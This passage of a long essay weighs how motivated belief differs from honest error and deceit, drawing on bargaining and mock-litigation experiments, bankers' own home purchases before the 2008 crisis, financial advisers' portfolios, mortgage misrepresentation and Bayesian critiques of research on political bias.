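| | Average private valuation | Distance from the professors' $14m | Shift the agents attributed to their role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents, Experiment 2 | $17.6m | +$3.6m | +$0.89m |
| Buyers' agents, Experiment 2 | $9.8m | −$4.2m | −$0.13m |
| Sellers' agents, Experiment 3 | $16.5m | +$2.5m | +$1.14m |
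| Buyers' agents, Experiment 3 | $11.3m | −$2.7m | −$0.61m |

The distances in the table come from subtraction. The article reports that the sellers' agents in Experiment 2 were only $2.9 million above the professors, which is inconsistent with its own average of $17.6 million. Either way, the agents badly underestimated their bias.

The agents did not deny their bias altogether, however. When asked in Experiment 2 how much their role had biased them, on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave an average answer of 4.6. This is a little odd, because someone who knows his figure is too high and is being paid for accuracy can lower it. Perhaps the agents had corrected for the bias they could see but couldn't see the rest. Or perhaps it only occurred to them that they might be biased when they read the questionnaire. Neither possibility makes them liars, but they weren't wholly unaware of their bias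 either, so it would be too simple to call their motivated reasoning unconscious bias.

The agents could also bet on their private figures, doubling the bonus to $6 by accepting a tighter margin of $1.5 million. In Experiment 3, 57% took the bet, although only 25% of the agents were that close. People who knew they had slanted a number would be foolish to bet on it, so the bets are some of the better evidence that the agents believed their figures. Their bets were also no better than chance at identifying the accurate valuations, so any suspicion they had of being biased did not help them tell good estimates from bad ones.

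### The interest or the role?

A motivated belief must be sincere, but it must also come from the person's interests, and Experiment 2 produced an awkward result on that second requirement. Moore and colleagues paid the agents in three ways. Some received a flat $9. Some received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million the price moved in their client's favour. The rest received $3 and could earn up to $10 more in "future business", which the client would award or withhold after the negotiation.

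The form of payment affected what the agents said in public. About half of those paid a flat fee or by results endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, but only 17% of those hoping for future business did. The others in that group suggested changes, and two-thirds of the changes made the client's position more extreme. The form of payment made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a good price, leaned towards their client. Moore and colleagues accept that it is hard to call these agents self-serving, and think they were influenced by having to answer to someone whose wishes were plain.

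The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of money on beliefs. Its 56 agents were split among six combinations of side and payment, about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also tiny. An agent paid by results earned an extra 50 cents if the price moved by a million dollars.

A larger experiment without payment supports the same conclusion, though. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise that randomly assigned 391 law students to represent the government, represent the defendant, or sit as a judge in an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. After an argument that usually lasted ten minutes, the students predicted in an anonymous survey who would win. About 50% of those who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those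 who had represented the defendant and 40% of the judges.

For most of the students, the bias appeared within 40 minutes of learning their role. Students who had known their role for five days were about as biased as the rest. In the last two semesters Spamann reminded half of the students, just before they predicted, that they had been advocates and that he now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect on the bias, although with so few students he could not rule out a sizeable one. He also points out that a gap of 30 percentage points would arise even if 70% of the students were unaffected.

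Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". The students were no longer advocates when they made their predictions and no longer had a reason to favour a side, but they were still biased. He thinks this fits better with theories in which people who lean one way early on interpret later evidence to fit that leaning. On that view, the bias has little to do with what people want. Someone who has spent half an hour thinking up arguments for the government will have them in mind when he is asked who will win, even if he dislikes the government.

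The argument isn't decisive, because a belief can outlast the motive that produced it. Clifford's shipowner would probably have gone on thinking his ship sound for some time after he had sold it. But these experiments do combine two things worth separating, having something to gain from a conclusion and having the job of arguing for it. The mock litigants and the agents had that job whatever they stood to gain, so their results are good evidence that people believe their biased judgments, but weaker evidence that self-interest produced the bias.

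### A bonus with no side to argue

Separating the two requires people who have a financial interest but no position to argue for. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy and colleagues asked people to advise a client on which of two investments to choose, and paid them a bonus for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned which recommendation would earn the bonus before they looked at the investments, and others learned it afterwards.

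The advisers who heard about the bonus before examining the two investments were more likely to recommend the one that paid them than those who heard about it afterwards. Greed alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups could earn the same bonus, and an adviser willing to mislead the client for money could have done so in either group. The difference must come from people who would recommend the investment that paid them if they knew about the bonus while examining both, but not if they had already examined them without knowing.

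The experiment also included a version in which the investment that paid the adviser was obviously a bad choice. Some advisers still recommended it, and it made no difference when they had heard about the bonus. This fits the idea that self-deception needs room for interpretation. The advisers could not talk themselves into a plainly worse investment, just as Kunda's future opponents could not talk themselves out of a perfect quiz score. Most of those who recommended it anyway must have known what they were doing, though some may have been careless or confused. So knowing self-interest and motivated reasoning both occurred in the same task, and the clarity of the evidence affected how much of each there was. In the ambiguous version, one could not tell from the recommendations alone which advisers were knowingly self-interested and which had deceived themselves.

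Advisers who heard about the incentive early may have come to think that the profitable investment was better, or they may have settled for thinking it was defensible and avoided forming a view on which was better. The timing does not show which happened. The second possibility is close to wilful ignorance, and a person in that state might choose differently with his own money. An adviser who hears late no longer has this option, since he already has a view and would have to go against it. In both explanations the adviser needs an excuse he can accept, and both suggest that hearing about the incentive late protects the client, but only the first involves a sincere belief in the recommendation. Private payment for accuracy helps test for sincere belief in a way that timing cannot, so the agents' slanted valuations are worth having alongside the advisers' recommendations, even though the agents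 had a side to argue.

### Small sums and inexperienced people

Autor cautions that participants in the mock lawsuits were inexperienced, that the stakes were low, and that people in experiments may do what they think the researchers expect. The last concern should matter least in *Bribing the Self*, because each adviser saw only one order of events and had nothing to compare it with.

A bonus of $1 or $3 may be too small to make a person abandon a position he has just defended, so some people may have reported "private beliefs" they didn't hold in order to stay consistent. A larger bonus would rule this out, but it would also make people think harder. A real executive has much more to gain from the convenient answer than the participants did, and usually nobody offers him a bonus for the inconvenient one. The experiments don't show what happens when the rewards for convenience and accuracy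 are both large. If people really can't see most of their own bias, as the agents' answers suggest, a larger reward for accuracy should help only to the extent that it leads them to look at the evidence again.

Inexperience is probably less of a problem than it appears. Among the auditors in Experiment 1, neither age nor years in the profession affected the results. Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience would cure a litigant of bias, because he would have to lose repeatedly and then blame his own judgment instead of the judges'. There is even some evidence that experience makes the bias worse. *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995) describes an experiment in which only people assigned roles they knew well from long experience were over-optimistic about the result. This is a single finding, but it would make sense if people who know a role well can think of more arguments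 for it.

Practising lawyers are biased as well. Spamann cites a study by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) in which lawyers predicted the outcomes of their own cases and leaned towards their own side. The cases had real consequences, but lawyers have some choice about whom they represent, and those who thought well of a case may have been readier to take it. Evidence from working professionals therefore has the selection problem that random assignment solved, but it also allows sincerity to be tested with far larger sums, by looking at what people do with their own savings.

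## Did bankers and financial advisers believe what they sold?

Someone who knows a product is bad is likely to keep his own savings out of it, whatever he tells his customers. The own-money test therefore checks sincerity by comparing what people sell or recommend with what they buy for themselves. The friend in *The Spectator*'s reply to Clifford would have passed, because he meant to sail in the doubtful ship himself.

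Some sellers choose differently for themselves than for their clients. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) cites a study by the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson, who found that estate agents' own homes stayed on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold for more. The agents apparently knew that waiting could bring a higher price but didn't press their clients to wait. Cases where sellers buy what they sell are harder to interpret, because they may buy a bad product to reassure customers or because they enjoy owning it.

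### Bankers' own homes

During the American housing boom, banks pooled home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments, a business called mortgage securitisation. House prices in twenty large cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. The losses on mortgage securities helped cause the financial crisis of 2008. Many people found it hard to believe that insiders hadn't seen the crash coming.

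Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested what insiders believed by looking at their homes. A home is usually a large part of a family's wealth, and buying one doesn't affect a banker's bonus, so the purchase should show what he really expects house prices to do. Shares in his own bank would be a worse guide, since he might hold them out of loyalty.

They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and traced their homes through public records. Most were vice-presidents or managing directors, and many had the job of working out what mortgage securities were worth. The researchers compared them with 400 equity analysts, who worked for similar firms and also received bonuses but did not cover housebuilders, and with 400 lawyers outside property law. They then tested four ways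 in which managers who knew that a crash was coming might have shown it:

| Form of awareness | What aware managers should have done | What the managers did |
|---|---|---|
| Market timing | Given up homes in 2004–2006 | Gave up 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners in 2005, against 4.4 for analysts and 6.0 for lawyers |
| Caution | Avoided second homes and moves to more expensive ones in 2004–2006 | Made 12.1 such purchases per 100 homeowners in 2005, against 7.0 for analysts and 8.2 for lawyers |
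| Performance | Gained more than others from buying and selling in 2000–2010 | Did 2.7 percentage points worse from it than the analysts |
| Conservative spending | Bought cheaper homes relative to income during the boom | Paid 3.4 times their income on average, up from 3.2 before the boom; analysts went from 2.9 to 3.1 |

The managers did not show awareness on any of the four tests. The clearest result was for purchases of second homes and more expensive homes. In 2005, the managers made about 7 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for whether people already owned several homes. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and not statistically significant. Each group had 400 people, so the managers made at most about 40 such purchases in 2005.

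The managers' homes also did badly as investments, returning 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' homes between 2000 and 2010. Part of this gap came from homes they already owned in 2000, and the 2.7 points in the table came from their later purchases and sales. The difference between the managers and the lawyers was again not significant. The calculation assumes everyone had enough cash to buy without a mortgage, so it probably understates the real gap.

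The 161 managers on the selling side of mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than the 239 on the buying side, by 6 percentage points on the measure of gains from trading, even though the sellers should have been the most likely to know that the securities were bad. Managers were also further ahead of local analysts in buying second homes and more expensive homes in southern California than in New York, where the bubble was far smaller, although that comparison rests on only 52 Californians. Both results are evidence against the view that people closer to the problem were more aware of it.

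A banker could buy a bigger house simply because he earned more, and the managers' average income, as stated on mortgage applications, rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But managers who expected the boom to end should have expected their bonuses to end too, and should have spent a smaller share of their income on a house. They didn't, although the income figures are patchy. They had evidently counted on incomes that did not last, since in 2007 and 2008 they were quicker than the other groups to sell homes bought in the boom, mainly because those who lost their jobs sold.

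The managers also did not seem to be passing the risk to their lenders. They borrowed about 80% of the price, much like other buyers, and did not favour states where a lender can take the house but not pursue the borrower for the rest of the debt.

Cheng and colleagues caution that the managers' own home purchases don't reveal what they thought of subprime loans, because the managers were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit). The researchers also could not see the managers' full finances, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere, though this was difficult and expensive. Finally, the tests cannot show why the managers were unaware of the bubble. Their jobs may have distorted their judgment, or they may have made an honest error because nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available.

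The finance professor John Griffin objects in *Ten Years of Evidence* (2020) that most of the people sampled were too junior to see how much fraud there was in total. He adds that those who did expect a crash might have planned to sell before it came, or thought their own area would escape. His point about seniority is fair, and an average over 400 people could hide a few dozen who knew. His suggestion that they planned to sell in time is less persuasive, since as a group they missed the peak. Griffin discloses that he owns a firm that is a party to lawsuits against banks over mortgage fraud. That is a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense, which is a reason to check his reading of the evidence but not to reject it.

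Griffin concludes that researchers have not agreed on whether top bankers saw the crisis coming. He cites Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, who found that bank chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and lost an average of $30 million each. He also cites Peter Cziraki, who found that chief executives and other insiders at banks with more exposure to property sold more shares in 2006 than insiders at banks with less.

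### Advisers who took their own advice

The bankers' homes are evidence of what they believed about housing, but only indirectly of what they believed about the mortgage securities they sold. Financial advisers allow a more direct comparison because they can buy the same funds they recommend. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) compared a large sample of Canadian advisers with their clients. Both groups traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, diversified too little, and preferred expensive, actively managed funds to cheap index funds.

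The advisers' net returns were about −3% a year, similar to their clients'. This appears to be a shortfall from what they should have earned for the risks they took, not a yearly loss of 3% of their money. In the 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues put both groups' returns, after fees, 2% to 3% a year below that benchmark.

According to the draft, the data came from three Canadian firms and covered 4,733 advisers and 565,780 clients between 1999 and 2013. Index funds and similar passive funds made up 1.4% of the clients' investments and 1.1% of the advisers'. Advisers received commission on their own purchases, which made expensive funds somewhat cheaper for them. Even including this discount, the average adviser's annual performance was within 0.21 percentage points of his clients'.

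Three facts count against the possibility that advisers privately preferred index funds and held expensive ones only so that they could tell clients they owned them too. Clients could not see an adviser's account unless he chose to show it. Advisers would have done better by copying their clients' portfolios exactly, so they gave up more money than the pretence required. The strongest is that they went on investing in the same way after they had left the industry and had no clients to impress. The advisers' investments are better evidence of sincerity than the bankers' homes, both for that reason and because advisers held the same product they sold.

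But Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) found in an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice*, that these advisers also made trades that served only themselves. Most of the clients' money was in funds that paid the adviser about 5% at purchase and charged the client a penalty for selling early. The penalty shrank each year and disappeared after seven. The adviser could then move the client to another fund at no visible cost to the client, usually into a type that paid the adviser 1% a year instead of 0.5%.

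Sales of these funds jumped at exactly 84 months, when the penalty expired. Clients who wanted to change their investments might have waited until then, so the timing alone doesn't prove much. But among clients who bought a new fund at that point, 88% bought one of the same type as the old, compared with 38% at other times. Those 88% were not changing the type of fund they held, and few can have needed the cash. It is hard to think of a sincere belief about investing that would justify such a switch in that month.

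Linnainmaa and colleagues also asked how much advisers' pay and beliefs contributed to clients' habits. Differences in advisers' pay explained 0.4% of the variation in how strongly clients chased recent returns. Adding how strongly the advisers chased returns with their own money raised this to 11.2%. The advisers' own habits predicted far more than their pay did, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

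Pay may have mattered more than the comparison suggests, because the comparison measures only differences between advisers. If commissions encourage all advisers to believe in expensive funds, the comparison will miss that shared effect, and the belief will look like an independent cause. The advisers may equally have held the belief before anyone paid them, since people who think index funds are best have little reason to become advisers.

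### What insiders knew about the loans

The evidence of deceit in the mortgage business is also strong, and some of it concerns people of the same rank as the managers whose homes Cheng and colleagues studied. Lawsuits against banks including Morgan Stanley, Deutsche Bank and J.P. Morgan uncovered emails and instant messages in which staff described mortgage securities as garbage. The messages came from people who put together collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which are securities built mainly from the riskier parts of other mortgage securities. Cheng and colleagues note that such messages rarely came from top executives.

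Emails of this kind are a skewed sample, because lawyers search millions of messages for the damaging ones. Comparing loan records avoids this problem. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that the sale documents for 7–14% of loans gave false information about the borrower's stake in the house. Borrowers defaulted on these loans 70% more often than on similar ones. Securities from every reputable firm in the business included such loans.

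Some false entries may have come from borrowers lying to lenders, but lenders could hardly have missed others. Griffin reports that about 10% of loans in securities without government backing had a second loan on the same house, made on the same day, that investors were not told about. In about two-thirds of such cases, the same lender had made both loans. He also reports that in his study with Gonzalo Maturana, 48.8% of loans had a hidden second loan, an inflated valuation, or a false statement that the borrower would live in the house.

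The banks that packaged the loans into securities had also paid outside firms to check samples of the loans. Griffin writes that 11 banks acknowledged, in settlements with the US Justice Department, that they had let through loans that did not meet their own standards and that the problems were widely known inside the companies. Banks have paid at least $137 billion in public settlements over such securities. A bank may settle to avoid a worse outcome in court, so the payments are weaker evidence than the detailed admissions.

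The rating agencies, which graded the securities for investors, had similar problems. Standard & Poor's held back a stricter model for rating CDOs because using it might lose the agency business. An analyst at Moody's worried that if the agency assumed mortgage securities would tend to fail together, "our Aaa will be even harder to achieve", referring to Moody's top rating. The analyst had noticed what the evidence implied and was thinking about the consequences for the agency.

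The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an official ten-member panel, concluded in 2011 that financial firms had traded mortgage securities they "never examined, did not care to examine, or knew to be defective". These are different states of mind. Selling a security one knows to be defective is deceit. Not caring to examine it is closer to wilful ignorance, or to the recklessness that Lord Herschell counted as fraud. A firm that never examined it may simply have trusted the rating.

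The Commission found "a systemic breakdown in accountability and ethics", but it also said it was "simplistic" to blame the crisis on greed and hubris, according to CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011). HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* reports that the six Democrats endorsed the report and the other four members dissented.

Economists also disagree about how much harm the deceit did. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) argues that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions, and so probably played no significant part in the crisis. In a 2013 version of their study, Piskorski and colleagues found no sign that the misreporting had affected the securities' prices when they were first sold. Griffin infers from this that investors did not know about it. The dispute matters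 for explaining the crisis, but it hardly affects the evidence about what the sellers knew.

### Bad loans and rising prices

A banker could know that a loan was not what its documents said without believing that house prices would fall across the country. Records of misreported loans help show what bankers knew about the loans, and what bankers did with their own homes helps show what they expected of house prices. In a summary of their research for the policy site VoxEU, Cheng, Raina and Xiong say that their findings do not contradict the evidence of lax lending. They argue that if Wall Street was complicit in relaxing lending standards, it did so without expecting a wider crash.

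Rising prices made this combination easy to sustain. Suppose a borrower with an invented income owes $190,000 on a house worth $200,000. If the price rises by 10%, he can sell for $220,000 and repay everything, even if he could never afford the monthly payments. If it falls by 10%, the house is worth $180,000, which is less than the debt. The first outcome was common during the boom, so for several years bad loans looked better than they were. Stein (2009) told the US Senate's banking committee that lenders used the gains on people's homes to refinance troubled loans. When borrowers worried about their payments rising, lenders routinely told them that they could always refinance.

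Griffin doubts that banks could see the data on poor loans and mounting defaults and still be optimistic about housing. This objection is good for 2007, when defaults were visible, but weaker for 2004 or 2005, when rising prices still kept many borrowers from defaulting. It also holds only if the people who saw the data made the large decisions. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that the chief executive of Citigroup said a huge holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention", and that Merrill Lynch's top managers were surprised to learn how many of these supposedly safe securities their company held. Executives had reason to claim ignorance after the crisis, but both banks lost heavily on the holdings, which they would presumably have sold if their leaders had understood them.

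Griffin describes banks that bet against the riskier slices of mortgage securities but kept the AAA slices, which are first in line for repayment. They planned to profit when the riskier slices failed and then sell the AAA slices, but those collapsed before the banks could sell them. Griffin puts fraud at the centre of the crisis, yet even on this account the banks seem to have been sincerely wrong about how well they had protected themselves.

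The false belief may also have made the deceit easier. A manager who expects house prices to keep rising can tell himself that a false entry on a loan file will hurt nobody, because the house will cover the debt. No direct evidence shows how many managers reasoned this way. But Cheng and colleagues point out that pay can affect this kind of judgment, citing a field experiment by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper in which badly designed incentives distorted bank loan officers' judgment and beliefs. Such a banker would be lying about the loan but sincere about the housing market, much as a Canadian adviser could believe in expensive funds and still move his client to a new one in the 84th month for the commission.

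## How can motivated belief be told apart from plain error and from deceit?

The bankers' homes are good evidence that they were sincere about house prices, but not that an interest shaped their beliefs. Sceptics of motivated reasoning have mostly attacked the claim that interests shape beliefs, and their best argument is that people with no interest in the answer can reason in exactly the same way.

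### Different starting points

Suppose that two people with no stake in a ship hear that a surveyor has reported it unsound. They know nothing about him. Each thinks it equally likely that he is careful, in which case his reports are right 90% of the time, or careless, in which case they are right 50% of the time. But one of them has seen the ship come through many storms, and the other has seen a sister ship break up. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives these results:

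| | Chance the ship is sound, before the report | Chance the surveyor is careful, after it | Chance the ship is sound, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the ship survive storms | 90% | 26% | 79% |
| Saw the sister ship break up | 10% | 62% | 5% |

The person who trusts the ship would expect a careful surveyor to call it unsound only 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) and a careless one to do so 50% of the time, so when the surveyor calls it unsound, she concludes that he is probably careless. The other person reasons the same way and concludes that he is probably careful. If he had called the ship sound, they would have swapped opinions of him. Neither is unreasonable, but an observer who saw them praise the evidence they agreed with and criticise the rest would probably diagnose motivated reasoning.

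*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that many experiments on political bias fail to separate people's motives from their prior beliefs. In one standard design, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its result suits the reader's politics. In another, they attribute the same information to one party or the other. Either change affects more than the reader's motives, because a result that people dislike usually also contradicts what they already had reason to believe. A review of research on climate opinions, *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, similarly concludes that the findings are consistent with people wanting the truth but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

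The criticism also affects Kahan's finding that reflective people are more biased about politics. For *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin and colleagues asked Americans how likely various political statements were to be true, then showed them the word "TRUE" or "FALSE" for each. Participants had been told that these signals were right two times in three, so the researchers could calculate what each person should have concluded. More reflective people came closer to the right answer, and there was little sign that reflection magnified political bias. But Kunda's account depends on people finding arguments, and a single word gives a clever person nothing to argue with, unlike a long risk report.

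Better designs can separate motives from prior beliefs. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as how crime had changed under Barack Obama. For each question they gave a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or that it was lower, and judged whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. By their own account, either source was equally likely to send either message, so the message gave them no information about the source. In Thaler's model a wish acts like an extra piece of evidence:

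log-odds(truthful source, given the message) = log-odds(truthful source) + φ(m₁ − m₂)

Here m₁ is how much the person wants the source to be truthful, given what the message said, m₂ is how much he wants it to be lying, and φ is how strongly these wishes affect him. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, φ is zero.

People judged messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages that did not. They also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected those mistakes. The effect is moderate, but it appeared on eight of nine political topics and again in a replication a year later. Other research is less consistent. Thaler lists three studies that found people learned more from good news than from bad, and five that did not.

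Varying the order of information also avoids the problem, because someone who follows Bayes' rule should end up with the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in. This is why the timing mattered in the experiments with the lawsuit and the investment advisers. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) used the same idea in two experiments on real ballot proposals, each with 1,500 Americans. In one, participants learned which party's politicians backed a proposal either before or after reading a reason for or against it. The order made no detectable difference, even though an endorsement from their own party made participants about 12 points more likely to support the proposal, which looks like bias.

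In the other experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side after reading the information, those assigned to argue for the proposal ended up 7.1 points more favourable to it than those assigned to argue against it. When they learned their side beforehand, the gap was 11.8 points. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians, who argue for a living, may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters. As with Spamann's law students, though, the cause may be the role rather than a wish to believe, since participants who knew their side before reading also knew which facts they would need.

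*Of preferences and priors* describes four experiments, with 4,010 participants, in which some people judged a study's methods before learning its result. Their ratings served as a benchmark for those of people who knew the result. An unexpected result can be a fair reason to doubt a method, as it was with the surveyor, so concealing the result would not have been enough to isolate the effect of preferences. The researchers therefore modelled preferences and prior beliefs separately, and found that each biased people's judgments independently of the other.

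The prior-beliefs critique therefore undermines much of the evidence for motivated reasoning, but not all of it. It also leaves open where the prior beliefs came from. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Andrew Little models how a wish about one thing can affect beliefs about another. Someone who wants to think well of a politician may decide that a critical newspaper is biased, and will then have an apparently good reason to dismiss its next story. Little and Nunnari accept that a motive is almost impossible to detect if it only affects people's starting beliefs, because those people respond to new evidence just as an honest person with the same beliefs would. They consider this less serious in the long run, since enough evidence should eventually bring people's beliefs closer together. But a shipowner has to decide before the ship sails, and may not have enough evidence by then.

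### Optimists who choose optimistic jobs

A belief may also lead to an interest rather than result from it. Stock analysts tend to recommend a company more warmly if their own bank has handled its share issues. The bank's fees may have influenced them, but Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, point out two other possibilities. Analysts may choose to cover companies they already like, and an analyst's sincere enthusiasm may have encouraged the bank to take on the company.

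Experiments can rule out differences in temperament by assigning interests at random, but real careers are not random. The next best method is to compare the same person under different interests. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* does this for political sympathy by comparing one analyst's forecasts for companies whose chief executives belong to different parties. It also compares two analysts covering the same company at the same time. Analysts were more pessimistic and less accurate about companies whose chief executive did not share their politics. A pessimistic temperament can't explain why the same analyst's forecasts differ in this way between companies.

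An investigator can sometimes tell motivated belief from error or deceit in a single person by finding out what he thought before he had anything to gain. If a banker wrote in 1998 that house prices could not fall across the whole country, and joined the mortgage business in 2003, his bonus did not create that belief, though it may have kept him from giving it up. His optimism can explain why he took the job, but not why he then dismissed each warning that reached him there. Anyone who defends him by pointing to his earlier view therefore needs to show that he also handled later evidence fairly.

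### Knowing "at some level"

Some critics will think the middle category too generous, because people who avoid an unwelcome truth must have some idea of what they are avoiding. The research partly supports them. Thaler observes that evidence is more consistent for people avoiding information and remembering it selectively than for their misjudging new information when it arrives. Avoidance in particular seems to require some suspicion of what the information would show. For example, a manager who cancels a safety review presumably has a guess about what it would find.

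But suspicion falls short of knowledge. Someone who refuses a test for Huntington's disease fears a result they don't know, and may have no settled belief about it. Many people who avoid information are therefore wilfully ignorant rather than deceitful, though criminal courts sometimes treat wilful ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. Wilful ignorance is also hard to separate from motivated belief, but the details of a case can help. An executive who never thinks to order a review of a product that is selling well is closer to motivated belief. One who cancels the review a week after seeing a worrying draft is closer to wilful ignorance, unless the draft convinced him, in which case he is being deceitful.

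Saying "he knew at some level" can also let an accuser keep the accusation whatever the evidence shows. Knowledge usually affects what people do. For example, they may sell their own holdings, warn a relative, or start to word their assurances more carefully. If a thorough search finds no such behavior, it is hard to say what the hidden knowledge consisted of, or how this person differed from one who didn't know.

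### When everyone has a motive

Almost everyone has some interest in almost everything they believe, so motive is nearly always available as an explanation. In the Discover article, Kahan warns that such explanations become circular unless someone identifies the mechanism by which the interest shaped the belief. Otherwise, the belief's usefulness is the only evidence that the person held it for that reason.

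Predictions based on specific mechanisms can fail. Little and Nunnari predicted that party endorsements would matter more when people saw them first, and found that they did not. PsyPost's *Why voters reject opposing facts* reports that none of three tests supported the idea that voters reject political facts to avoid bad feelings. The theory is therefore testable in general, though some popular versions are probably too sweeping. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research does not justify describing partisan motivated reasoning as pervasive or inevitable.

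Motivated belief is easier to misjudge in a single case. A banker has an interest in his bonus, but also in his reputation for good judgment and in keeping his savings. After a crash, a critic can pick whichever interest would have favoured what the banker believed. Critics can guard against this by naming the interest, and the belief it should have favoured, before they look at what the person thought.

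An interest alone is also weak evidence that an error was motivated. Suppose 95% of executives who make honest errors stand to gain from them, as do all executives who make motivated errors. Learning that an executive stood to gain then raises the odds of a motivated error by only about 5%.

Proof that a motive shaped a belief would not show that the belief was false. Dismissing a claim because of what the speaker stands to gain is a fallacy called the appeal to motive, and people who commit it often show only that a motive was possible. This objection is correct, but it does not invalidate the category of motivated belief, because "motivated" describes how someone came to hold or keep a belief, not whether the belief is true.

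A motive affects how much someone's word counts as evidence. If a shipowner would call his ship sound whatever its condition, his assurance gives passengers no information. They should disregard it and inspect the hull, but they have no reason to treat it as a sign of rot. The same applies to accusers, who also have motives. Little and Nunnari remark that both sides of a political argument often feel equally sure that the other side is the biased one.

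### Tests for a single case

Someone investigating a particular decision can't assign interests at random or rerun events in a different order, but six kinds of evidence can help. The table shows what one would expect from a clear example of each state of mind:

| Evidence | Deceit | Motivated belief | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public statements | Differ | Agree | Agree |
| Personal stakes | Keeps his own money out | Shares the risk | Shares the risk |
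| Concealment | Hides what he knows | Hides little, but may avoid looking | Hides nothing |
| Scrutiny of good and bad news | Accepts bad news in private | Checks bad news harder | Checks both equally |
| Response to contrary evidence | Changes his story | Finds new reasons to keep his view | Changes his mind |
| Disinterested people with the same information | Mostly got it right | Mostly got it right | Made the same mistake |

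Statements, stakes and concealment mainly help separate deceit from sincere belief, and the rest help separate motivated belief from honest error. Testing one claim at one date works best, because the answer can differ between claims and change over time.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared the recommendation and the profit forecast that an analyst issued for the same company on the same day. Small investors take recommendations at face value and large investors discount them, so an analyst who wants to mislead has more reason to inflate the recommendation than the forecast. Among analysts whose banks had handled the company's shares, those with more optimistic recommendations gave more pessimistic forecasts, which is hard to explain as sincere enthusiasm. By this measure, more than half of all analysts distorted their advice strategically. But a single mismatch is weak evidence about an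 individual, because analysts who had shown a mismatch on a stock had a 62% chance of showing another next time, compared with 49% for those who hadn't.

Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, looked for fund managers who sold a share while an analyst they were connected to was publicly recommending it. These managers were more likely to vote for that analyst in industry competitions, apparently as a reward for a private warning. Someone who says the same thing in private as in public is probably sincere, unless he also has a reason to pretend in private, as a chief executive does when writing a memo to his own board.

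What a person does with his own money helps show whether he believes his claim if the stake is large for him, depends on the claim being true, and is hidden from the people he wants to persuade. Selling is ambiguous, since people also sell shares for unrelated reasons, such as paying for a divorce. Keeping the shares suggests that he is sincere, but not that he is open-minded, because a large stake that he can't get rid of may itself encourage denial.

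**Concealment.** A person who hides a report understands how others would read it but may sincerely think they would be wrong. Falsifying the figures is stronger evidence of deceit, because a person has to know the real figures to change them. An empty file could mean that there was nothing to hide, or that the staff had learned not to write things down.

**Scrutiny of good and bad news.** As the surveyor example shows, honest people with strong prior beliefs will also check unwelcome reports more carefully, so it helps to look at how the person treated surprisingly good results. Someone guided by his prior beliefs should recheck those too, whereas someone guided by his wishes will tend to accept them. Few records are complete enough to show this, and the test can't be applied to a person who received only bad surprises.

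What people say about contrary evidence can be misleading. The heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's study criticised the research on caffeine but still moved their beliefs substantially towards it, as Tappin and colleagues note. It is more useful to ask how much evidence should have been enough to change someone's mind. If independent surveyors of the kind described above keep reporting that the ship is unsound, an owner who began 90% sure of it should think it probably unsound after three reports. One who began 99% sure would need six. An owner who is still confident after ten reports is hard to defend, but after four it depends on how sure he was at the start and whether he had good grounds for it.

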